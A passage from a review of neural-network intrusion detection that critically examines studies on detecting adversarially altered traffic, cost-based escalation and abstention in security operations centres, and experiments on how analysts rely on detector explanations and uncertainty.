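Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison on traffic. They tested four ways to tell altered flows from unaltered ones:

- The baseline combines Monte Carlo dropout with an estimate of how common similar inputs are in the training data. It comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), which found that dropout uncertainty differed between altered and normal images.
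- The noise check adds small random changes to a flow and measures how much the detector's output varies. A large variation suggests that the flow is close to the decision boundary.
- The neighbour check compares the detector's output with that of a second model, which labels a flow according to the known flows near it. A disagreement suggests that someone has altered the flow.
- MANDA combines the noise check and the neighbour check in a logistic regression.

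In the table, a false alarm is an unaltered flow that the method flags as altered. The ranges cover the three standard tests.

| Method | NSL-KDD, caught at 5% false alarms | NSL-KDD, caught at 15% false alarms | CIC-IDS2017, false alarms when 95% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density | 13–28% | 96–98% | 42–65% |
| Noise check | 17–71% | 54–99% | 19–83% |
| Neighbour check | 94–98% | about 100% | 3.8–9.4% |
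| MANDA | 93–98% | about 100% | 2.5–7.0% |

On NSL-KDD, the baseline has an AUROC of at least 0.90, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it misses most altered flows because too many ordinary flows look just as suspicious. The baseline also includes the density estimate, so the results don't show how well dropout uncertainty would work alone.

The noise check did especially badly on CIC-IDS2017, where the detector had to name the type of attack. Its AUROC in the one-step test was 0.66, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for three detectors that each separated a single type of attack from benign traffic. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to using the same amount of noise everywhere, although some classes are much closer together than others. A fixed amount may be too large for one boundary and too small for another.

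The neighbour check was much better than either uncertainty method. The paper's introduction says MANDA caught 98.41% of altered flows at a 5% false-alarm rate in the strongest test, but the detailed results show that this figure is for the neighbour check alone in a different test. MANDA caught 95.9% in the strongest test. The main lesson is that using a second model of a different kind revealed more than measuring the detector's own uncertainty.

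Even MANDA would produce too many flags for a SOC to review. Suppose a network has a million flows a day, including 100 malicious ones, and an attacker has altered all 100. At its best setting in the table, MANDA would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 25,000 ordinary flows, so fewer than 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Computing time is less of a problem, because at 0.26 milliseconds per flow, MANDA would process a million flows in less than five minutes.

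*Adversarial Attack Detection Approach for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Değirmenci, Özçelik and Yazıcı, 2024) combines reconstruction error with aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and entropy. Its abstract reports a detection rate of 92% to 100% but no false-alarm rate. The detection rate is hard to judge without one, because the dropout baseline above also catches more than 96% if 15% of ordinary flows are allowed to trigger it.

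In *UNBUS*, Taheri (2022) used an ensemble to defend a botnet detector against an attacker who corrupts the training data. In evasion, the attacker alters traffic after training, so good results against corrupted training data would not show that an ensemble can recognise evasion.

For evidential networks, the relevant evidence comes from images. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) tested whether training on altered images makes them more robust. The result depended strongly on how heavily incorrect evidence was penalized, and the training could become ineffective. The penalty a developer chooses already affects how much uncertainty the network reports, so it may also affect how well the network can be protected.

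### Changed explanations as a signal

If altering traffic changes the detector's label, it may also change the reasons for the label. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) tested whether changes in SHAP values can reveal altered traffic. They trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and the closely related GRU, on ToN-IoT. Each input was five consecutive flows, and the network assigned the last one to one of ten classes.

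The LSTM and GRU networks both had an accuracy of 0.96 on unaltered traffic. One small change to the inputs, calculated from the network's gradient, reduced accuracy to 0.61 for the LSTM and 0.51 for the GRU. Repeated small changes reduced it to 0.33 and 0.35, respectively.

The 0.96 is probably too high. Each group of five flows shares four with the next group, and Maseno and colleagues assigned groups to the training and test sets at random, so many of the test flows were also in the training set.

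The fall in accuracy also doesn't measure successful evasion. Any wrong label lowered accuracy, including benign traffic labelled as an attack and one attack mistaken for another. The test also altered feature values directly, without the limits that Wang and colleagues used to keep traffic plausible. The results for individual classes can't show which attacks escaped, because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the one-step test, for example, the GRU's F1 score for denial of service is 0.78 in a table and 0.14 in the text.

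To detect alterations, Maseno and colleagues explained each input twice, before and after the change. They measured the "drift" of the explanation as the average change in the SHAP values:

D(x) = (1/F) Σ_i |φ_i(x) − φ_i(x′)|

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, F is the number of features and φ_i is the SHAP value of feature i. Suppose the SHAP values for login rate, packet size and duration are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 before the change, and 0.10, 0.15 and −0.30 after it. The absolute differences are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.40, so the drift, which is their mean, is 0.28.

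They also measured top-k overlap. In this example, the top two features are login rate and packet size before the change, and duration and packet size after it. Only packet size is in both pairs, so the overlap is 0.5. A simple rule flags an input if its drift is high or its overlap is low. A learned detector uses logistic regression to combine the overlap with several measures of drift, including the largest change in any SHAP value.

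| Detector of altered inputs | Inputs explained | AUROC, LSTM | AUROC, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 100 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Learned detector | 100 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Simple rule | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The learned detector has results only for the small sample. Its scores are consistent with a test on 30 inputs, where one more correct classification could raise its F1 score by about five percentage points. In the larger test, the simple rule detected 72% of the positive cases for the LSTM and 71% for the GRU, with false-alarm rates of 15% and 14%. Maseno and colleagues used a faster version of SHAP for this test, so the change of explainer, as well as the larger sample, may have lowered the AUROCs.

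### The missing clean copy

Calculating the drift, D(x), requires the original version of the same input, but a live detector receives only the altered traffic. Anyone who had both versions could see that they differ by comparing them directly, without SHAP.

Maseno and colleagues' definition of a positive case makes this problem worse. They counted an altered input as "adversarial" only if the alteration changed the detector's label, and as "normal" otherwise. Anyone with both the original and altered inputs could therefore classify every case correctly by running the detector on each and comparing the labels.

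It also means that the "normal" cases were altered inputs that hadn't changed the label. The published rates for the larger test fit this reading. They imply that about 37% of the cases were positive for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU, the same as the shares of labels that changed in the one-step test. The false-alarm rates of 14% and 15% therefore don't show how often ordinary traffic would trigger the rule. The experiment does show that explanations tend to change more when the label changes, much as Munilla and Khammas found with DeepFool, but it doesn't show that a live system could use this to detect evasion.

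To be usable, a detector would have to judge an input's explanation without having the unaltered original for comparison. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) did this for images in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They calculated SHAP values for the inner layers of a network and trained a second network to distinguish the values of normal images from those of altered ones. Once trained, the second network needs only the SHAP values of the image being checked. A detector could do the same for network flows by checking whether the SHAP values of a flow labelled benign resemble those of other benign flows. But benign traffic is varied, so many ordinary flows would also have unusual explanations.

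In one study of traffic, such a trained check failed badly on new data. *An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples* (Nguyen, Do Hoang and colleagues, 2023) used SHAP to choose important features in NSL-KDD, then trained a convolutional network to recognise altered flows from them. The network examines only flows that the main detector has labelled benign, and it doesn't need the original flow for comparison. It reached 99.46% accuracy on the first test set but caught only 2.37% of altered flows on a second set, drawn from the benchmark's separate test data.

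The published figures imply that the network flagged 32 of the 1,348 altered flows in the second set and about 140 of the 2,895 normal ones. It was thus about twice as likely to flag a normal flow (4.8%) as an altered one (2.4%). Its accuracy on this set was 65.7%, lower than the 68.2% it would have had by never flagging anything.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the main detector's weak performance to the test data and to the small samples they used to choose features and create training examples. Their first test was also too easy. They added artificial flows that lie between existing examples to the set of altered flows before dividing it into training and test data, so many test examples must have been near-copies of training examples.

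### Attackers who know about the check

All these methods look for traces that standard attacks leave by accident, and an attacker who knows about the check can try to avoid leaving them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested this on images. A check based on dropout uncertainty caught 96% of altered handwritten digits, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal ones. When the researchers redesigned the attack to evade the check, the check still caught 60% of the altered digits, but their next attack fooled it 98% of the time. The paper bypassed ten detection methods in total.

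Among these traffic studies, only Wang and colleagues report a test of this kind. They assumed that the attacker knows about the noise check and therefore moves flows further past the decision boundary. In the mildest version of the attack, the detector's probability for the wrong class was 10 percentage points higher than for the true class, and in the most extreme it was 80 points higher. With two classes, an 80-point lead means the wrong class has a probability of 0.9.

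| Method | AUROC, 10-point lead | AUROC, 80-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise check | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Neighbour check | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MANDA | 0.95 | 0.98 |

As expected, the noise check weakened as the detector became more confident in the wrong label. The neighbour check became slightly stronger because it disagreed more clearly with the detector. This is good evidence that the detector's confidence alone doesn't defeat MANDA.

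But the attacker in this test tried to avoid only the noise check. Someone who also knew about the neighbour check would try to make both models label the flow benign. Wang and colleagues argue that this would only work if the flow stopped being an attack, since a working attack stays close to other attacks. That assumption about the features may not hold for every attack. Zaro's networks labelled most unseen password guessing as benign even though nobody had disguised it, which suggests that a harmful flow can have a very ordinary summary.

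Maseno and colleagues state that they did not test an attacker who takes the explanations into account. Such an attacker might try to change the label while keeping the SHAP values close to normal. Whether this is possible on real traffic is an open question, but the attack on LIME and SHAP that Arreche and Abdallah adapted shows that explanations can be manipulated.

Developers can also train a network in ways that make evasion harder. *From Hardening to Understanding* (Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. The other method adds examples that lie close to the decision boundary and satisfy rules about what traffic is possible. Both methods were more accurate than an ordinary network. Such training doesn't depend on recognising altered traffic later, but an attacker may still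 find changes that the training examples didn't cover.

### Who should see the explanations

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a detector's explanations can make evasion more successful. Organisations should therefore treat explanations as sensitive security data. Analysts need them to investigate alerts, but a person whose connection was blocked should not be told which features led to the block. A company that sells detection as an online service should be equally careful about returning attributions with every result, because a customer could be an attacker.

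The same caution applies to detailed uncertainty scores, because an attacker could use them to learn whether a change has brought a flow closer to the decision boundary. An attacker may also take over an analyst's account, so the organisation can record who requests explanations inside the SOC and look for unusual numbers of requests.

Restricting access makes the attacker's work harder but does not prevent evasion. Wang and colleagues' altered flows often fooled models other than the one they were designed for, so an attacker may be able to learn enough from a substitute model to evade the real detector without seeing its explanations.

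## What should happen to an alert the detector is unsure about?

In a SOC, an analyst either escalates an alert, which opens an investigation, or closes it. The right choice depends on how likely an attack is and how serious each kind of mistake would be. A detector that can abstain adds another option, but someone has to review the cases it leaves undecided.

### When to escalate

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. C_FN is the cost of closing a real attack (a false negative), and C_FP is the cost of investigating a harmless flow (a false positive). Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is cheaper when

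p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, so an analyst should investigate even an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

A ratio of ten is low for a serious attack. If a false alarm takes five minutes of an analyst's time, a missed attack counts as only 50 minutes. The detector in the earlier example raises about 1,000 false alerts a day and catches 99 malicious flows. At ten to one, reviewing the false alerts takes about 5,000 minutes and catching the malicious flows is worth 4,950, so the SOC would do slightly better to ignore all the alerts. At a hundred to one, the threshold falls to about 0.01 and catching the same flows is worth 49,500 minutes.

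The rule compares p with real costs, so p has to be calibrated. Suppose a detector gives each flow in a group a 0.05 probability of being an attack, but 20% of them are attacks. At a cost ratio of ten to one, the rule closes them all, at an expected cost of 2 units per flow, when escalating them would have cost 0.8 units per flow. The rule makes this wrong decision even if the detector ranks the flows well.

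Calibration can fail badly when traffic changes. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) compared a small neural network with other detectors after applying temperature scaling to all of them. On the official test set of UNSW-NB15, the expected calibration error of the supervised models was at most 0.066. When the models were trained on earlier days of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on a later one, it was between 0.39 and 0.45. With errors that large, a threshold of 0.091 no longer has its intended meaning.

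### A simulation of three alert displays

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated how the display of an alert might affect these decisions. They used UNSW-NB15 and two models that are not neural networks, logistic regression and a random forest. Each display corresponds to a fixed rule:

- The baseline shows only the predicted label, and the analyst escalates if the raw score is at least 0.5.
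- The "misaligned" display shows the raw score, and the analyst escalates only if it is at least 0.7.
- The "aligned" display shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty category and a recommendation. The analyst escalates if the probability is at least 0.091 or the category is "high uncertainty", which covers probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55.

The cost in the table counts ten units for each missed attack and one for each false alarm.

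| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned display cuts the cost to about a sixth of the baseline for logistic regression and a fifteenth for the random forest. The misaligned display raises the cost for logistic regression but slightly lowers it for the random forest, although Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that it is worse for both.

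No analyst took part in the simulation. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that people who see a raw score will wait until it reaches 0.7 before acting, and that people who see a recommendation will always follow it. The table therefore compares three thresholds and doesn't measure how the displays affect people's decisions. They describe a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leave it for future work.

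The uncertainty category can't have contributed to the improvement either. It covers probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, which are all above the 0.091 threshold, so the rule would escalate those alerts anyway. Chowdhury and Tanvir also tried cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1, which give thresholds from 0.167 to 0.048, all below the band. The band could change a decision only if a missed attack cost less than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. To be useful, a band would have to extend below the cost threshold and use information that p doesn't contain, such as disagreement between several networks.

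The aligned display changes the calibration and the threshold together, so the results don't show how much each one helped. Applying the 0.091 threshold to the raw scores would have separated their effects.

Another, simpler policy to beat is escalating every flow. Chowdhury and Tanvir don't state the size of their test set, but the official one has 45,332 attacks and 37,000 benign flows. If they used it, the cost of escalating every flow would have been 37,000 units, less than the 43,256 for logistic regression with the aligned display. The random forest's cost would still have been half that of escalating everything.

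On the same assumption, the baseline random forest caught 40% of attacks and raised false alarms on 33% of benign flows. Santillana's random forest could catch 95% of attacks on the official test set with false alarms on 14% of benign flows, so part of the apparent gain may come from an unusually weak baseline.

The thresholds also can't be applied unchanged to a live network, where attacks are far rarer than in the test set, so uncorrected probabilities are too high. If one flow in 10,000 is malicious, a flow needs a probability of about 0.999 on the benchmark's scale to have a 9.1% chance of being an attack. On a network with a million flows a day, the aligned random forest's false-alarm rate of 49% would produce about 487,000 false alarms a day.

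### When to abstain

A system that can block traffic by itself has three options: allow the flow, block it or refer it to a person. Let C_B be the cost of blocking a harmless flow and C_R the cost of a review. If reviewers always reach the right answer, allowing the flow has an expected cost of p × C_FN, blocking it (1 − p) × C_B, and referring it C_R. Referral is the cheapest option when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_B

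Suppose a review costs 1 unit, blocking a harmless flow costs 5 and missing an attack costs 100. To minimise the expected cost, the system should allow flows whose probability of being an attack is below 0.01, block those above 0.80 and refer the rest to analysts. It would refer a flow that is 95% likely to be benign but block one that is 85% likely to be an attack. A referral range centred on 0.5 would send analysts the wrong cases because missing an attack costs much more than blocking a harmless flow.

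Many systems abstain when the highest class probability falls below a fixed cut-off. Santillana tested whether this works for new attacks by withholding one attack family at a time. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network abstained on an average of 37.5% of the withheld family's flows in UNSW-NB15, but almost none in CIC-IDS2017. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 increased these averages to 97.3% in UNSW-NB15 and 17.8% in CIC-IDS2017.

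On CIC-IDS2017, the network labelled most flows from the missing families as normal with near certainty. Any confidence cut-off high enough to defer those flows would also defer much of the ordinary traffic.

### Detectors that abstain

*WisdomNet* adds an output unit to a neural network that signals when the network should not classify an input. *Trustable Network Intrusion Detection System through Wisdomnet and Uncertainty Measures* (Vij, Tran and Tran, 2024) applies this idea and Monte Carlo dropout to intrusion detection, with rejected cases going to a human administrator. The abstract reports that the classification error fell to zero at a "substantial rejection rate", but doesn't give the rate.

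Zero error means little without the rejection rate, because a detector that rejects everything also makes no errors. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, sets out the problem as

R = A × Q

where A is the share of cases the system decides, Q is the error rate among those cases, and R is the share of all cases that it decides wrongly. A system can keep R at 5% by deciding only 5% of cases and getting every one wrong. In one training run, Li saw a tree-based model meet its error limit by never deciding a case at all, though this didn't recur when the model was retrained.

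Li solves this by requiring a minimum for A as well as a maximum for R. If R is at most 5% and A is at least 50%, then no more than 10% of the system's decisions are wrong, and it decides at least 45% of all cases correctly. Li tested a conformal method on six language models that named the attack technique behind an alert. The error stayed within its limit in 90.3% of the configurations, and the models correctly handled 83.4% of alerts on average. But all these alerts were real attacks, so the test doesn't show whether a system could safely dismiss false alarms.

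Al-Masri (2025), in *Deciding When Not to Decide*, combined a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression, and gave each prediction an "indeterminacy" score, which is high when several classes have similar support. The score averaged 0.62 for wrong predictions and 0.24 for correct ones, so higher scores are associated with errors. However, the cut-off for each class is the 80th percentile of that class's scores, so about a fifth of cases are flagged however good the detector is, which would be about 200,000 a day on a network with a million daily flows.

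A more elaborate design comes from Hassan, in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware CNN-BiLSTM and Neutrosophic Petri Net Framework for Real-Time IDS/IPS*. A neural network classifies a window of traffic. The size of its conformal prediction set, the entropy, signs of changing traffic and a risk score then combine into one measure of uncertainty. A Petri net, a diagram in which each step happens only when its conditions hold, chooses the action:

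- Inspect the traffic in depth if uncertainty and risk are both high.
- Block it if an attack is probable and uncertainty is low.
- Allow it if it is probably benign and uncertainty is low.
- Quarantine everything else.

When the system defers a decision to an analyst, the flow will often be over before the analyst sees it, because a flow may last only a few seconds. Quarantine gives the system a way to handle the flow in the meantime. The system doesn't use SHAP values to make this choice, but it logs them so that an administrator can check them later.

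Hassan's figures are targets and provide no evidence that the design works. Hassan describes the numbers in the results section as projections from typical published ranges, which real results must replace before final submission, and the conclusion lists building the full model as the next step. The abstract reports an accuracy of 99.84%, with 0.29% of malicious traffic allowed and 1.7% of benign traffic blocked. It also reports that the share of unknown traffic sent to quarantine rose from 42.0% to 91.8% with conformal prediction. Elsewhere, the paper gives rates of 3.85% for quarantine and 1.25% for deep inspection.

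### The work that deferral creates

Deferring even a small share of traffic creates a lot of work for analysts. If a detector defers 0.5% of 1,000,000 flows a day, analysts receive 5,000 cases. At five minutes each, these take about 417 hours, which would occupy 52 analysts for an eight-hour shift. At the median rate Li cites, 20 to 30 alerts an hour, they would take 167 to 250 hours. Hassan's targets for quarantine and deep inspection add up to 5.1% of traffic, or 51,000 cases a day, if those percentages refer to all flows.

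Most of this work would go to harmless traffic. If the network had 100 malicious flows a day and all of them were among the 5,000 deferred cases, 98% of the reviews would still be of harmless flows. The reviews would then be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost at least 49 times as much as a needless review. If only ten of the malicious flows were deferred, a missed attack would have to cost at least 499 times as much.

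A SOC can instead set the number of reviews by the analyst time available. Forty spare hours allow 480 reviews at five minutes each, so the system could defer the 480 flows for which a review is expected to save the most. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 2019 study that selected alerts under limited analyst capacity, but only in simulation and with threats that didn't change. A fixed limit keeps the queue manageable when traffic drifts, but it also leaves a larger number of uncertain flows unreviewed.

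Another automated system could check the deferred flows first, but a signature-based one may not help much. Santillana ran Suricata with about 52,700 rules on the original CIC-IDS2017 recordings. It raised alerts on 2.2% of password-guessing flows and 0.06% of port scans, compared with 2.2% to 4.8% of benign flows. The method of matching alerts to flows may have inflated the benign figures. Even so, a Suricata alert would be weak evidence that a deferred flow was one of these attacks.

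Reviews have a lasting benefit because they produce labels. When Santillana added labelled flows from the missing attack families to the training data as outliers, average abstention on those families in UNSW-NB15 rose from 37.5% to 87.9%. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, although the network's separate attack score became much better at detecting these flows. But analysts can label only the flows that reach them, and the original CIC-IDS2017 network would have deferred almost none of these.

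### Grouping similar cases

Analysts might save time by reviewing similar cases together. The system could calculate SHAP values for each deferred flow and group flows with similar values. Flows in one group might look suspicious because of their login rate, and flows in another because of their unusual packet size. If 5,000 flows form 200 groups and an analyst checks three flows from each, the review takes 50 hours instead of 417.

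The saving depends on each group containing only one kind of traffic. Suppose a group of 25 flows with almost identical explanations contains 24 from the earlier backup script with an expired password and one from an attacker. An analyst who checks three flows at random would miss the attacker's flow 88% of the time and might then close the whole group. Separating flows by source address before grouping them and checking unusual flows individually would both help in this case.

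*SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, describes analysts examining only outliers and a sample of events from each new cluster. Kalakoti and colleagues describe earlier work in which analysts labelled whole clusters of security events. Both methods group the events themselves. Tian and Wang group attacks by the p-values of their reconstruction errors, which is closer to grouping by explanation.

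No published study appears to have tested grouping deferred flows by their explanations. A test would need to compare this method with grouping by the original features, allow the same number of reviews for each, and count the attacks that analysts close along with harmless flows in the same group.

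## Do uncertainty and explanations help analysts catch the detector's mistakes?

The cost calculations for referring flows to analysts assumed that a reviewer always reaches the right answer. But an analyst may accept a wrong verdict or reject a correct one, and the information shown with an alert can affect both. Simulations in which analysts follow fixed thresholds can't measure this effect, so it has to be tested in experiments with people. Many studies only ask analysts for their opinions about displays. A few measure decisions, and fewer still report separately what people did when the detector was wrong.

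### Agreement and appropriate reliance

An analyst's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the detector's mistakes they catch. Suppose a detector gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 alerts. One analyst accepts 80 of the correct verdicts and rejects the other 10 along with all 10 wrong ones. A second analyst accepts everything. Both make 90 correct decisions, but the first catches every mistake and the second catches none. The rate of agreement with the detector isn't enough either, because a display that raises agreement may have persuaded analysts to accept correct verdicts, wrong ones or both.

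An experiment can separate these effects by asking people to judge an alert on their own, showing them the detector's verdict and explanation, and letting them change their minds. Two measures summarise the result:

- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers alerts that the person first judged wrongly and the detector judged correctly. It is the share on which the person switches to the correct answer.
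- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers alerts that the person first judged correctly and the detector judged wrongly. It is the share on which the person keeps the correct answer.

Someone who always follows the detector has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Appropriate reliance means both are high. RSR is more relevant to catching mistakes, but it leaves out people who accept a wrong verdict at first and then use the explanation to spot the error.

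### What analysts think of the displays

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC and showed them two alerts for a network scan. One came from a Suricata signature, and the interviewees could read the rule behind it. The other came from a neural network trained on the reconnaissance attacks in UNSW-NB15, and the interviewees saw it with no explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation listed the three highest-scoring features and briefly described how they might have influenced the result.

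The interviewees found the signature alert detailed and easy to understand. They didn't expect either kind of alert to be faster to analyse, but they thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge. One of them said that SHAP and LIME pointed to features they would never have thought to check, which would speed up their work. This could help, but an unfamiliar feature at the top of the list may also be a quirk of the training data, like the constant payload that Tian and Wang found. The interviews covered one scenario and didn't measure analysts' decisions, so they can't show whether analysts would tell a useful feature from a quirk.

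The interviewees also wanted to know how well the model behind an alert had performed in the past. A note that 9% of a detector's earlier password-guessing alerts were real is a simple uncertainty estimate. It reflects the attack rate on the analyst's own network, but it doesn't identify unusual alerts.

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Nine of the interviewees sorted incoming alerts, eleven responded to incidents, and four hunted for threats or held senior posts. The survey included pictures of dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines.

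Interviewees mostly wanted a short summary, known signs of compromise and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using attribution graphs or the "prediction uncertainty" field while handling live alerts, although one thought both might guide a deeper investigation later. Another said a confidence percentage would mean more with context about how the system arrived at it. Even an accurate uncertainty estimate may therefore have little effect during triage if analysts don't look at it.

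According to the abstract, participants were consistently willing to accept explanations from a less accurate system if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The interviews only weakly support this. One analyst said that extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when it failed. That is a prediction, and Rastogi and colleagues didn't test whether analysts do learn to recognise the other 40%. If analysts accept weaker systems because the explanations look relevant, they may also accept wrong verdicts, which can come with relevant-looking explanations too.

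Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises as explanations become more detailed and falls once they become too complex. They assigned complexity levels and trust scores to statements from the interviews. They published a selection of 20 scores, in which trust averages 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. These scores show the proposed rise in trust but no fall at high complexity. They also don't measure decisions, and more trust is an improvement only when the detector is reliable.

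### What analysts achieve without AI

To judge whether a display helps, we need to know how well analysts do without one. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own network, using their usual tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

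Two of the cases were real threats: a blocked connection to a server that controls infected machines, and a malicious script. The other four were false alarms, including a scheduled vulnerability scan and ordinary traffic from software developers. The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72, or 83%. Calling every alarm false would have been right 67% of the time. They recognised 41 of 48 false alarms and 19 of 24 real threats, so they did about equally well on both.

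The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions than at getting them right. Only 22 decisions were both correct and correctly explained, or 31% of all decisions and 37% of the correct ones. The 39% in the abstract matches 22 of the 57 explanations that accompanied correct decisions. The gap varied widely between cases. All 12 analysts recognised the vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained why. Eleven recognised the developer traffic as harmless, but only one could explain why.

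Some analysts may have known more than they managed to write in about five minutes per case. The paper also scores one case, a Windows connectivity check, as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm. If the footnote is right, three of the twelve analysts judged this case correctly instead of nine, and overall accuracy falls to 75%.

These results suggest that analysts often reach the right answer by intuition. A detector's explanation might give them a reason for that answer, but it might also give them something to repeat without checking. Some analysts who correctly identified the blocked connection justified their decision with only the name of the alert or text copied from the monitoring system. Analysts could copy SHAP values just as easily. A written reason that matches the detector's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has examined the traffic.

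Many of the analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in a database of the organisation's machines. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts struggled to find and organise it under time pressure. If so, a display that shows less information may help them more than one with an extra chart.

### Choosing what to show

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested ContextBuddy, an assistant that selects which groups of features to show for each alert. It learned to do this from the choices of simulated analysts. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, then classified 12 cases by type of attack. They saw all the features for four cases and only ContextBuddy's selection for another four. For the last four, they started with the selection and could switch to all the features.

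SHAP values were available in all three conditions, so the study compares selections of features and can't show whether SHAP itself helps. The display also gave evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. The table shows how many of the 13 participants classified each kind of case correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of case | All features | Selected features | Selection with a switch |
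|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the detector recognised | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Benign flow that the detector recognised | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| False alarm | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Missed attack | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Total out of 52 | 34 (65.4%) | 45 (86.5%) | 34 (65.4%) |

Showing only the selected features raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points and cut the average time per case by 24%, from 187 to 142 seconds. This is encouraging given how little experience the participants had.

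However, seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on false alarms. Each participant saw one false alarm per condition, and the first two conditions used the same two false alarms, in an order that varied between participants. Most of the improvement therefore comes from two cases, which experienced analysts might not have needed help with.

It is also unclear how much the participants were correcting the detector. ContextBuddy on its own correctly classified all three missed attacks and one of the three false alarms. In some of these cases, the selected features probably supported the right answer, even though the study counts the case as a detector error. Participants could then have improved by following the evidence on the screen, which is useful but different from noticing that the evidence is misleading.

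In the third condition, participants could compare the evidence from the selected features with the evidence from all of them. They reported that the two agreed on the easy cases and differed on the false alarms and missed attacks. The disagreement worked as an informal uncertainty signal and prompted people to look again, but nobody classified the false alarm correctly. A warning that a case is difficult may not help someone who lacks the knowledge to resolve it. This condition always came last and used the same four cases for everyone, so fatigue or harder cases may also have lowered the scores.

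Half the cases in this experiment would not reach an analyst in normal work, because the detector had labelled them benign. The high score on missed attacks shows that people can sometimes recognise an attack when shown the flow. In a SOC, an uncertainty estimate would first have to single out that flow from all the others.

### Explanations alongside wrong verdicts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured reliance on correct and wrong verdicts more directly. They asked 57 people who knew something about AI or machine learning to check 20 alerts about drones. The detector was XGBoost, which isn't a neural network. The researchers chose the alerts so that the detector was right on 14 and wrong on six.

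One group of 19 participants saw only the verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with SHAP values, charts of each feature's general effect, and counterfactuals, which show how an alert would have to differ to get another label. It also had a tool for changing feature values and seeing how the verdict and its confidence changed. A third group could get the same information by asking a large language model in a chat. Participants recorded a decision before and after using their interface.

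| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but someone who accepted every detector verdict without reading anything would have been right on 14 of the 20 alerts, an accuracy of 0.70. The chat group did no better than that, and the dashboard group beat it by an average of less than one alert per person.

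The published measures also allow a rough estimate of how often people accepted correct and wrong verdicts. Suppose each final decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict. If a is the share of correct verdicts that people accepted and b is the share of wrong ones, then

agreement = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.5 + (agreement − accuracy)/0.6, and a follows from either equation.

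| Display | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 93% | 70% |
| Chat | 93% | 80% |

By this estimate, explanations made people much more willing to accept correct verdicts but no better at rejecting wrong ones. People accepted about four of the six wrong verdicts with the dashboard, the same as with no explanation, and about five with the chat. The true numbers would be lower if some people rejected a wrong verdict but then chose another wrong answer.

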